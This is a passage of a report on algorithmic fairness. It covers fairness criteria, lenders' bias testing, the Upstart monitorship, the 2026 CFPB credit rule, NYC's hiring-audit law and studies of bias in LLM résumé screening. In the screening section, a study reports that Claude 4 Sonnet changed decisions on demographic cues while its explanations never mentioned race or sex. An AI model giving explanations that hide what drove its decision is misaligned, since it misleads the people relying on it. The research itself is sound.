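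Equal concern for everyone can lead to different cut-offs for different groups. The philosopher Robert Long, who rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, argues that decision-makers should give the harms of error the same weight for everyone and set their cut-offs accordingly. If a wrongful detention does 1.5 times as much harm to members of one group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their homes, the formula gives a cut-off of 60 percent for them instead of 50. Courts seldom have good figures for these harms, but even a uniform cut-off assumes that the average harm is the same in each group.

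### Evidence of unfairness or unfairness itself?

Fleisher treats statistical criteria as signs of whether a system is fair, not as part of what fairness is. On this view, a gap in error rates is a sign of unfairness, but an evaluator still has to find out what produced it. If equal error rates were part of what fairness is, a gap would be unfair whatever its cause. Evaluators often treat statistical criteria as necessary conditions for fairness when they check a finished system, and developers treat them as sufficient conditions when they train a model to satisfy them. Fleisher thinks both are mistakes.

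How much an evaluator can learn from a failed fairness test depends on what else they know. Suppose half of all lending models are unfair, and 80 percent of the unfair ones have a large gap in error rates between groups. If the groups default at very different rates, 60 percent of the fair models might have a large gap too. Finding one would then raise the probability that a model is unfair from 50 to only 57 percent. If the groups default at similar rates, perhaps only 10 percent of fair models would have a large gap, and finding one would raise the probability to 89 percent.

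A fairness criterion can lose its value as evidence when a model is trained to satisfy it. A lender with faulty repayment records for one group could adjust its model until the recorded error rates were equal across groups, without correcting the records. The model would then pass a test that might otherwise have exposed the faulty records.

Hedden's coin example shows that someone who finds a gap in error rates needs a further argument before calling the system unfair. The example is not a reason to stop measuring error rates, since Hedden agrees that failing the criteria he rejects may be evidence of unfairness.

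### Worse predictions for people who are already worse off

That further argument may come from facts about the society in which a system operates. The encyclopedia describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and if developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. They find the difference especially troubling when past injustice causes it. On this view, the higher error rate in room B is harmless, but a similar difference between rich and poor patients could be unjust.

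The view deliberately treats advantaged and disadvantaged groups differently. In the British blood-test study, doctors' records missed anemia more often in white participants and in less deprived ones. A model that copied those errors would be inaccurate but not unfair in Lazar and Stone's sense. Their account also depends on judgments that can't be derived from error statistics, about who is disadvantaged and how much lost accuracy is unreasonable.

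Grant's idea of evidentiary unfairness helps explain why accuracy can matter to individuals as well as groups. The two-group lender refuses 140 good borrowers in B because their scores are no better than those of many people who would default. If rent receipts would distinguish these borrowers at little cost, the lender has no good reason to deny them that way of proving they would repay. The coins' labels already contain all the useful information, so no further evidence would help in that case. Grant also defends a version of equalized odds as a requirement of fairness.

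Hedden would often look for the remedy outside the model. A fee for driving in the city center takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes, but Hedden would rather keep the fee and cut taxes for low earners than add exemptions to it. Similarly, a government could leave a risk model alone and change how officials use it, or address the poverty that produces high scores. Hedden concedes that the people who build a model often cannot make such changes, and that they may then have good reason to modify or abandon it even if it is fair in itself. In such cases, Hedden could recommend the same change as Lazar and Stone while disagreeing with them about whether the original model was unfair.

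### Hinsch's single criterion

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that procedural fairness between groups has a single formal criterion. A procedure is non-discriminatory if it "achieves equal predictive values across demographic groups". This is predictive parity for both positive and negative predictions, although Hinsch allows some deviation from exact equality. Hinsch separately requires that the risk of error be reasonable for everyone.

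Hinsch previously defended a criterion based on error rates but now thinks these rates measure the wrong thing. A false positive rate applies to people who lack the predicted trait, but a decision-maker does not know who they are. Suppose an airport scanner flags a passenger as a possible bomber. He knows he has no bomb, so he can use the false positive rate to judge how likely an innocent person was to be flagged. The security staff know only that the scanner flagged him, so they need to know how often its alarms are correct. Hinsch sees no general duty for decision-makers to act on what only the person being judged knows. He also warns that if regulators accept several conflicting criteria, companies can go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever is cheapest.

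Hinsch treats other complaints as matters of distributive justice, which requires that burdens on individuals be proportionate and that society's overall distribution of benefits and burdens be just. For example, low credit scores might burden young people too heavily merely because they have no credit history. A shortage of women in senior management could be unjust even if every hiring procedure were fair, since managers make decisions that affect everyone.

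Hedden's coin example is a problem for this criterion. Predictions of heads are correct 75 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent of the time in room B, so the algorithm fails the criterion even though no better algorithm is possible. As with Becker's outcome test, the result depends on both where the cut-off is and how far people are from it.

Hinsch's criterion also implies, surprisingly, that the two-group lender disadvantages group A, because a larger share of its refusals are wrong in A than in B. Yet the lender refuses a much larger share of the good borrowers in B. Hinsch can treat that difference in how good borrowers fare as a question of distributive justice. The criterion then settles whether the procedure discriminates in Hinsch's sense, but not whether the lender should use it.

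### Should predictions drive these decisions at all?

All these criteria assume that a prediction is a suitable basis for the decision. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan challenge that assumption in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict individuals' futures with machine learning and make decisions about them using those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems as case studies, and found that the same objections applied to all eight.

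Some of the objections are familiar from COMPAS and the Optum algorithm. The recorded target may differ from what the decision-maker cares about, social outcomes are hard to predict, and a model may be used on people unlike those in its training data. Another is that even an accurate prediction does not show which action would help, since a defendant likely to miss a court date may need a reminder or a ride rather than jail. People also need a meaningful way to contest a decision, which equal error rates would not provide.

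Comparing protected groups can also miss people whom a system excludes arbitrarily. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A model might learn to reject applicants named Jamila even if the name had nothing to do with repayment. Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem on its own, but becomes one if it shuts people out of important opportunities. If every lender uses the same model or the same data, a reliable borrower named Jamila may be unable to get a loan anywhere.

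Wang and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of showing that such a system is not harmful. This demand is reasonable when a prediction can put someone in jail, but it is harder to apply when an organization has to ration help, as the Kansas county did with 500 places for mental health outreach. Without predictions, the county would still need a way to choose people, such as a lottery, a waiting list or staff judgment. Human judgment can also be discriminatory. Albright, whose research the encyclopedia cites, found that judges were more likely to depart from a risk tool's recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. A fair comparison would therefore measure the errors and burdens of the alternative as well as those of the model.

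## How are lending and insurance models judged?

US lenders have compared their models with possible alternatives for longer than most organizations have, because they had a legal reason to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids it in mortgages and other housing transactions. Until recently, federal regulators applied both laws to unintended effects as well as deliberate discrimination.

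Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists to find out how lenders comply with fair-lending laws. Everyone they spoke to at a lender subject to these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. They interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and some people may have made their employers sound better than they were. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

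### From reviewing inputs to searching for another model

Lenders usually start by ranking their models by risk. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the closest review because they affect customers directly. Reviewers check whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They also test whether any input correlates strongly enough with a protected characteristic that it could act as a proxy. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep color-coded lists of inputs, with red for those that are banned, yellow for those that need more analysis and green for those with a clear link to credit.

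High-risk models then undergo disparity tests. For approvals, lenders often calculate the adverse impact ratio. For interest rates, they can use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If Black borrowers pay 14 percent on average, white borrowers pay 12.5 percent and the standard deviation is 5 points, the result is 0.3. Most lenders have to estimate race from names and addresses. Many test only for race and sex, although the law also covers age, religion and other characteristics. One engineer said that lenders had little interest in testing for the rest because regulators seemed satisfied.

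If a model fails, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. The most common method is to remove one input, retrain the model, and repeat this for each input in turn. This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it tests few of the possible alternatives. A model with 50 inputs has only 50 versions with one input missing, but more than a quadrillion possible combinations of inputs. Removing one input may also change almost nothing if others carry similar information.

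A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best. An engineer and former regulator said that removing one input at a time no longer works for complex models, and several others agreed.

Lenders have been slow to change partly because they worry about direct discrimination. Many believe that using data on race to build a model could itself be illegal, so they keep the data from the model's developers and have a separate team run the tests. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but could not see the test results showing what was wrong. Another lender gave its developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, then limited how often they could use it in case repeated tests revealed this indirectly.

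### Who decides how much accuracy to give up

The fair-lending team usually only advises. Business executives decide whether to adopt an alternative model, after weighing its cost against the legal risk of keeping the original. They also decide what counts as an acceptable alternative, and few lenders have a fixed rule for this.

The tolerance can determine the result, as these invented models show. Their accuracy is measured by KS, a common statistic in lending. KS is the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who score below the cut-off. In the earlier lending example, the lender refuses 60 percent of group A's defaulters and 10 percent of its good borrowers, which gives a KS of 0.5.

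| Model | KS | Loss of KS | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | None | 0.78 |
| Best version with one input removed | 0.485 | 3.0% | 0.80 |
| First candidate from a wider search | 0.492 | 1.6% | 0.86 |
| Second candidate from a wider search | 0.476 | 4.8% | 0.91 |

A lender that accepts no loss keeps the original model. It can raise the ratio to 0.86 if it accepts a loss of up to 2 percent, and to 0.91 if it accepts up to 5 percent.

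Many of the lenders in the study by Black and colleagues accepted almost no loss of model performance. Some modelers insisted on a KS of 0.5 when an alternative reached 0.49, and a former regulator knew of several companies that tolerated no change. A lawyer who works with lenders objected that the same companies let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it. If such a decline is too small to justify retraining, it is hard to argue that an equal loss is too large to accept in order to reduce a disparity. A lender could reply that retraining costs money and that the two losses would add up, which is a fair reason to limit the loss but doesn't justify refusing any loss.

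Supervision influenced these decisions more than lawsuits did. Financial regulators can inspect a lender without a complaint, while the EEOC, which oversees employers, mostly waits for complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know how a model scored them or others, so they are poorly placed to bring a case. One bank's lawyer said the bank searched for alternatives and documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant inspection.

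Inspections also encouraged paperwork. When a model has a disparity, lenders often write a memo for the regulator that lists the model's inputs, test results and the reasons for rejecting any alternatives. Some interviewees said their employers cared more about having a convincing memo than about finding a better model. One lender often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. The lack of precise rules allowed this, but also left other lenders free to try more effective methods.

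### When a disparity matches past defaults

One bank compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with the groups' past default rates. If the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past gap, the bank considers the fair-lending risk low and treats the past rates as a business justification for the remaining disparity.

This is close to one half of base rate tracking, the requirement that the gap in average scores be no larger than the gap in base rates. It assumes that a lender owes each group forecasts that are accurate on average, and that the reasons one group defaults more often don't add to that duty. That position has some appeal, because a lender that ignored real differences in risk could make loans that people cannot repay. But someone who accepts Hellman's duty not to compound injustice would reject it if past discrimination helps to explain the defaults.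 If the lender itself used to charge minority borrowers more, the higher payments may have caused some of the defaults it now cites.

The test also doesn't show whether a better model is available. In the two-group example, the original model approves 360 of the 500 good borrowers in B, and the improved model approves 450. Both can predict an average repayment rate of 50 percent, which matches the group's history, so a bank that used only this test would not learn that it could have approved 90 more people who would repay. The traditional legal test was stricter, since even a justified model could be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative served the lender's needs as well.

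### The dispute over Upstart's model

The main disagreement in an unusually open review of a commercial model was over how close "as well" has to be. Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model considers applicants' education and finances. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that considering education disadvantaged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

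Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10 percent more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges.

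Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found no single input that was likely acting as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not detect proxies that the model creates by combining inputs. The monitor did find a disparity in approvals for Black applicants, whose adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. That is the level at which the monitor began to look for alternatives, and it is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates, but their ratios were above 0.90. In the monitor's experience, credit models often show a significant disparity for at least one group.

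The monitor then searched for combinations of inputs and settings that would reduce the disparity, and found a model that it thought was probably a viable alternative. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis finished, so the monitor recommended using the method on future versions instead of adopting that alternative.

Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Both sides tested models on several sets of borrowers, using a confidential measure of error. The monitor calculated that chance would move the existing model's average error by no more than about 10 points in either direction about 68 percent of the time. The monitor presumed that any alternative whose average error fell within that range would serve Upstart's needs. Upstart instead compared the existing model and the alternative on the same borrowers and asked whether one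 was reliably worse.

An invented example shows how these methods can disagree.

| Set of borrowers | Existing model's error | Alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 120 | 127 |
| 3 | 110 | 116 |
| 4 | 90 | 96 |
| 5 | 80 | 86 |
| Average | 100 | 106 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor's range would run from 93 to 107 and include the alternative model's average. But the alternative scores 5 to 7 points lower on every set, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate.

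Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether accuracy has fallen, but it can't show whether the loss matters, because a model that is worse on every set fails however small the difference is. The monitor's range depends partly on the number of tests. With the 15 or more sets that Upstart normally uses, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points instead of 10, although a lost point of accuracy would matter just as much to Upstart. The difference did not affect the monitor's choice of alternative in this case.

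The monitor had more direct evidence that small losses in accuracy may not matter. It trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018, one designed to reduce the disparity for Black borrowers. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the fairer model did better on two of five subsets. However, the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove, so this was not a pure test of performance on future loans.

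By the time of Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tests every update for disparities and looks for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90. It has also developed a more advanced search method, in which a second model detects disparities and helps the first reduce them. Upstart planned to use this method mainly when a ratio is below 0.80, citing operating costs. According to Protect Borrowers, Upstart claimed its own approach could substantially reduce disparities in approvals. The monitor did not check that claim.

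Upstart argued that it depends more on accuracy than a bank does, because lenders and investors provide its capital. Estimates by the monitor, Relman Colfax, partly support this argument. A fairer model would probably have benefited Upstart directly but could have hurt it indirectly, through its effects on those partners. At predicting default alone, the fairer model performed almost the same as the existing one. Relman Colfax warned that lenders may rarely adopt a fairer model if it must be exactly as accurate, because developers have already tuned the existing model to the chosen measure. But it acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

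### Judging applicants by their school, sex or language

Like Upstart, the lender Earnest used information about applicants' colleges. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate at their college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest also allegedly rejected applicants automatically because of their immigration status. The company agreed to test and document its models. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether using the college default rate was unlawful.

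A college's default rate helps predict repayment, but it describes other people's conduct. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a more extreme case in 2018. A man with no record of missed payments had applied for credit to buy goods online. The lender scored him by his age, sex, first language and place of residence, using default statistics for each group, and turned him down. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The tribunal found that the lender had discriminated against him, and it prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

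The groups did default at different rates, but the tribunal did not accept this as a defense. It objected that the lender had relied on statistics about protected groups instead of assessing the man's own finances. This objection does not rule out prediction, since a score based on income and payment history at least reflects what the applicant has earned and repaid. The decision is therefore closer to Eidelson's demand for attention to a person's own choices than to a general objection to statistics. It also leaves open the harder case of judging applicants by their college's default rate, since choosing a college is partly the applicant's own decision.

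### Why insurance is different

Charging people according to the risk of their group is the core of an insurer's business. If drivers in one group have a 4 percent chance of making a $10,000 claim each year, and drivers in another have a 6 percent chance, the expected annual cost per driver is $400 in the first group and $600 in the second. A price that equals the expected cost is called actuarially fair. Comparing error rates makes less sense in insurance than in lending, because the insurer does not claim to know who will crash, and a careful driver who crashes was not necessarily a bad risk.

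If the two groups are the same size and the insurer charges everyone $500, the safer drivers pay $100 a year toward the others' costs. They might then move to a competitor that still charges them $400. A law that forbids every insurer to use the trait reduces this problem. The European Union has required equal prices for men and women since December 2012, after a ruling by its Court of Justice. The cost of ignoring sex falls mostly on the customers who would otherwise pay less, so the ethical question is whether they should share other people's risks.

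Loi and Christen (2021), in *Choosing how to discriminate*, argue that inaccurate predictions have different consequences in insurance than in medical diagnosis or criminal sentencing. How much accuracy an insurer should give up to avoid indirect discrimination depends on those consequences. Sharing costs is easier to defend for insurance that people need, such as health coverage, than for insurance on a luxury car. A price difference can also be inaccurate, as in the earlier example of red cars. Insurers may have little incentive to look for such mistakes. An outside specialist who spoke to Black and colleagues had not seen insurers test regularly for bias and doubted they would unless the law required it.

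### The 2026 credit rule

US lenders now also have less reason to test. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, issued a rule stating that the act creates no liability for unintended effects. Since July 21, the CFPB's regulations have not included the "effects test", which had been part of the credit regulations since 1977.

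According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed claims about unintended effects under the Fair Housing Act and the law against age discrimination in employment. Both laws contain phrases about effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which the CFPB takes to refer to the lender's intent. The CFPB concluded that legislators' statements when they amended the law could not override this wording.

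Critics answer that courts, regulators and Congress accepted the effects test for almost 50 years. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points to congressional reports that endorsed the test for credit and cited *Griggs*, the employment case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. The center also argues that the credit law contains the same language that *Griggs* interpreted. That argument is weaker because the employment law also includes a phrase about effects that the credit law lacks. A federal appeals court in Washington noted this difference in an earlier case but left the question open.

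Under the CFPB's final rule on fair lending, deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and so is using a neutral criterion as a proxy with the intention of favoring or excluding a group. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, therefore overstated what the rule permits when he called it an open invitation to big banks and technology firms to discriminate by race, in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. However, a lender that means no harm but keeps a model with an avoidable disparity is no longer liable under the rule. Under most accounts of wrongful discrimination, keeping such a model can be wrong even without bad intentions, so the rule brings credit law closer to the accounts that consider only attitudes. A separate constitutional argument against liability for effects could lead to the same result.

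Other laws still allow many claims about unintended effects. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on the subject. Laws in several states, including Massachusetts, New York and California, can also apply to other loans. Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading of the credit law either. The law firm Husch Blackwell therefore advises lenders to keep testing their models.

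Credit cards, car loans and personal loans of the kind Upstart arranges have lost the most protection, particularly in states without strong laws. If the CFPB's reading of the federal credit law is right, the dispute over the accuracy required of Upstart's alternative no longer matters under that law. The interviews suggest that many lenders will do less testing when inspectors stop asking for it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty to do so could create legal risk. Inspections began to change before the rule, when the CFPB announced that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence.

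Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. One plaintiff, the consulting firm BLDS, worked on the Upstart review, and Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect as planned. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the two sides have until January 12, 2027, to submit their arguments, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well agree with the CFPB.

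The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs, represented by NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, also object to two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restrict lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups.

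## How are hiring tools judged?

Employers, like lenders, never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. Lenders do learn whether their borrowers repaid, but employers may have only a supervisor's opinion of the people they hired. Evaluators therefore seldom know who was qualified and usually cannot test a hiring tool for equalized odds.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some earlier studies used substitutes for merit, comparing software's choices with recruiters' ratings or with lists of people companies had already hired. Both substitutes count recruiters' mistakes and prejudices as correct answers. Most audits avoid this problem by comparing selection rates.

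A hiring tool can select two groups at equal rates and still reject many more capable applicants from one of them. Suppose a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. If 30 of the men and 60 of the women could do the job well, the tool may have shortlisted every capable man, but it has missed at least half of the capable women.

### New York City's Local Law 144

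Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit centered on selection rates, post the results and notify applicants. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor must calculate and publish an "impact ratio", another name for the adverse impact ratio. The auditor calculates one for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

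Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the median test can't reliably detect bias, because it overlooks differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the test gives a ratio of 1. If the top 25 scorers are 20 men and 5 women, an employer that interviews only those 25 will interview four times as many men as women.

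The audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so it would not reveal that a tool rejected everyone over 50. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores are related to the job. The law also sets no limit on disparities. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold in the federal four-fifths rule, has complied with Local Law 144, though it may be breaking other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Applicants can ask for a different form of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

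### Few audits and little enforcement

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that bases its shortlist entirely on a score needs an audit, but it would not need one if it gave the score 40 percent of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60 percent.

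For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers may have used no covered tool, posted an audit where nobody could find it, or ignored the law. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8. This may mean that hiring tools rarely produce large disparities, but employers with worse results also had a financial reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more.

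In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits that employers had posted by early November 2024. Other researchers had counted 19 in the law's first six months.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent of them never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. All 32 companies had posted an audit, so these figures don't cover employers that posted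 none.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had too few resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had reported, or to study why so few people complain. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to complain, so better handling of complaints may not uncover many more violations.

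Germany is revising its main equality law, the General Equal Treatment Act. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) object that the draft does not address algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition software failed to recognize him. Such software makes more errors with groups underrepresented in its training data. Local Law 144 would not cover this case either, because the software was checking the identity of someone who already had the job.

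### Can the software recognize a better candidate?

Castleman and colleagues tested judgments of merit without observing anyone at work. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made a candidate weaker by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or stronger by adding preferred ones. A sensible recruiter should prefer the stronger candidate in each pair, who has every qualification the other has and more.

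Nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared the résumés in each pair and could pick a candidate or decline to choose. Newer models have since replaced them. On résumés written by Claude that differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 87 percent of the time, GPT-5 83 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 44 percent. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, the figures were 99, 98 and 76 percent. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reads both résumés. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average.

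The test counts every requirement in the job description as relevant. A model that enforced Duke Power's diploma requirement would have scored well, even though the diploma was largely irrelevant to the job. High accuracy therefore shows that a model follows the employer's criteria, which may be discriminatory.

Castleman and colleagues also had models compare equally qualified candidates whose résumés signaled different races or sexes, for example through an award from a professional association for Black women. A model should decline to choose between them. When the signals were explicit, the models wrongly chose White men in 14 percent of comparisons and candidates from the other groups in 24 percent on average. When the models had to choose, they selected White men least often.

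### What happens when only the name changes?

Earlier research had found bias in the opposite direction. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested résumé screening by retrieval, in which a model converts résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranks applicants by how closely their lists match the job's. Castleman and colleagues cite their study among those that found bias against minority groups.

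In other early tests, which asked chatbots for a decision, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests with more realistic instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and warned the models against bias in four ways. With short prompts, candidates of different races and sexes got interviews at nearly equal rates. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favor of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

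Removing names would not have solved the problem. The models also favored anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those in a Georgetown or Emory group. The models' written explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

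Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists for inputs about Black people and inputs about White people, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represents race. As the model read a résumé, they moved the résumé's value along that direction to the midpoint between the averages. If Black applicants averaged 4 and White applicants −2, every applicant would get a value of 1. They did the same for sex.

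The method kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, while scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed commercial model can't use it.

In the largest recent comparison, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The race test used 24,024 pairs per model, and a similar test of 13 models used 48,048 pairs for sex. The table shows six of the models.

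| Model and release date | Applicants advanced in the race test | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Men's rate minus women's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
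| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favored White applicants or men. Most of the gaps are small by audit standards, but Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is not. The model advanced 25 percent of applicants overall, or roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, so the rate for men was just under 0.8 times the rate for women.

### Why does the direction of bias differ between studies?

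One likely reason is that developers changed how they train models. After a language model learns from large amounts of text, developers train it further to behave as they want, which includes avoiding prejudice. Gao and colleagues suggest that this later training at first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then became more precise. Their results fit that explanation but don't test it, and include only one model from 2023. Retrieval models don't converse with users, so they may get less of this training, which could help explain Wilson and Caliskan's result.

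The measured bias also depends on the instructions and the job. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was making models favor Black applicants, but the gap remained after they deleted that language. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when they told the models to be highly selective. Castleman and colleagues saw smaller or reversed gaps for a sales job that required German.

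The wording of a job advertisement can also have an effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play applicants of different races and rate their interest in jobs. For advertisements with coded exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black applicants, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. This measures who might apply rather than whom a model would select, so it doesn't contradict the studies that found a preference for Black candidates.

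The choice of comparison group can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had no name. Comparing only the named résumés could miss that penalty.

An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for the same model. It has to test the model with its own instructions and advertisements, and repeat the test when either changes.

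Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair. Kassam and Marino count only harm to marginalized groups as racial discrimination, so their definition would not include a preference for Black applicants. A rejected White applicant could still object that race was irrelevant to the job.

### Are human recruiters any better?

Human recruiters also respond to names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago, applicants with White names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in that study at 1.6 points and note that GPT-3.5-turbo had a larger gap of 2.12 points.

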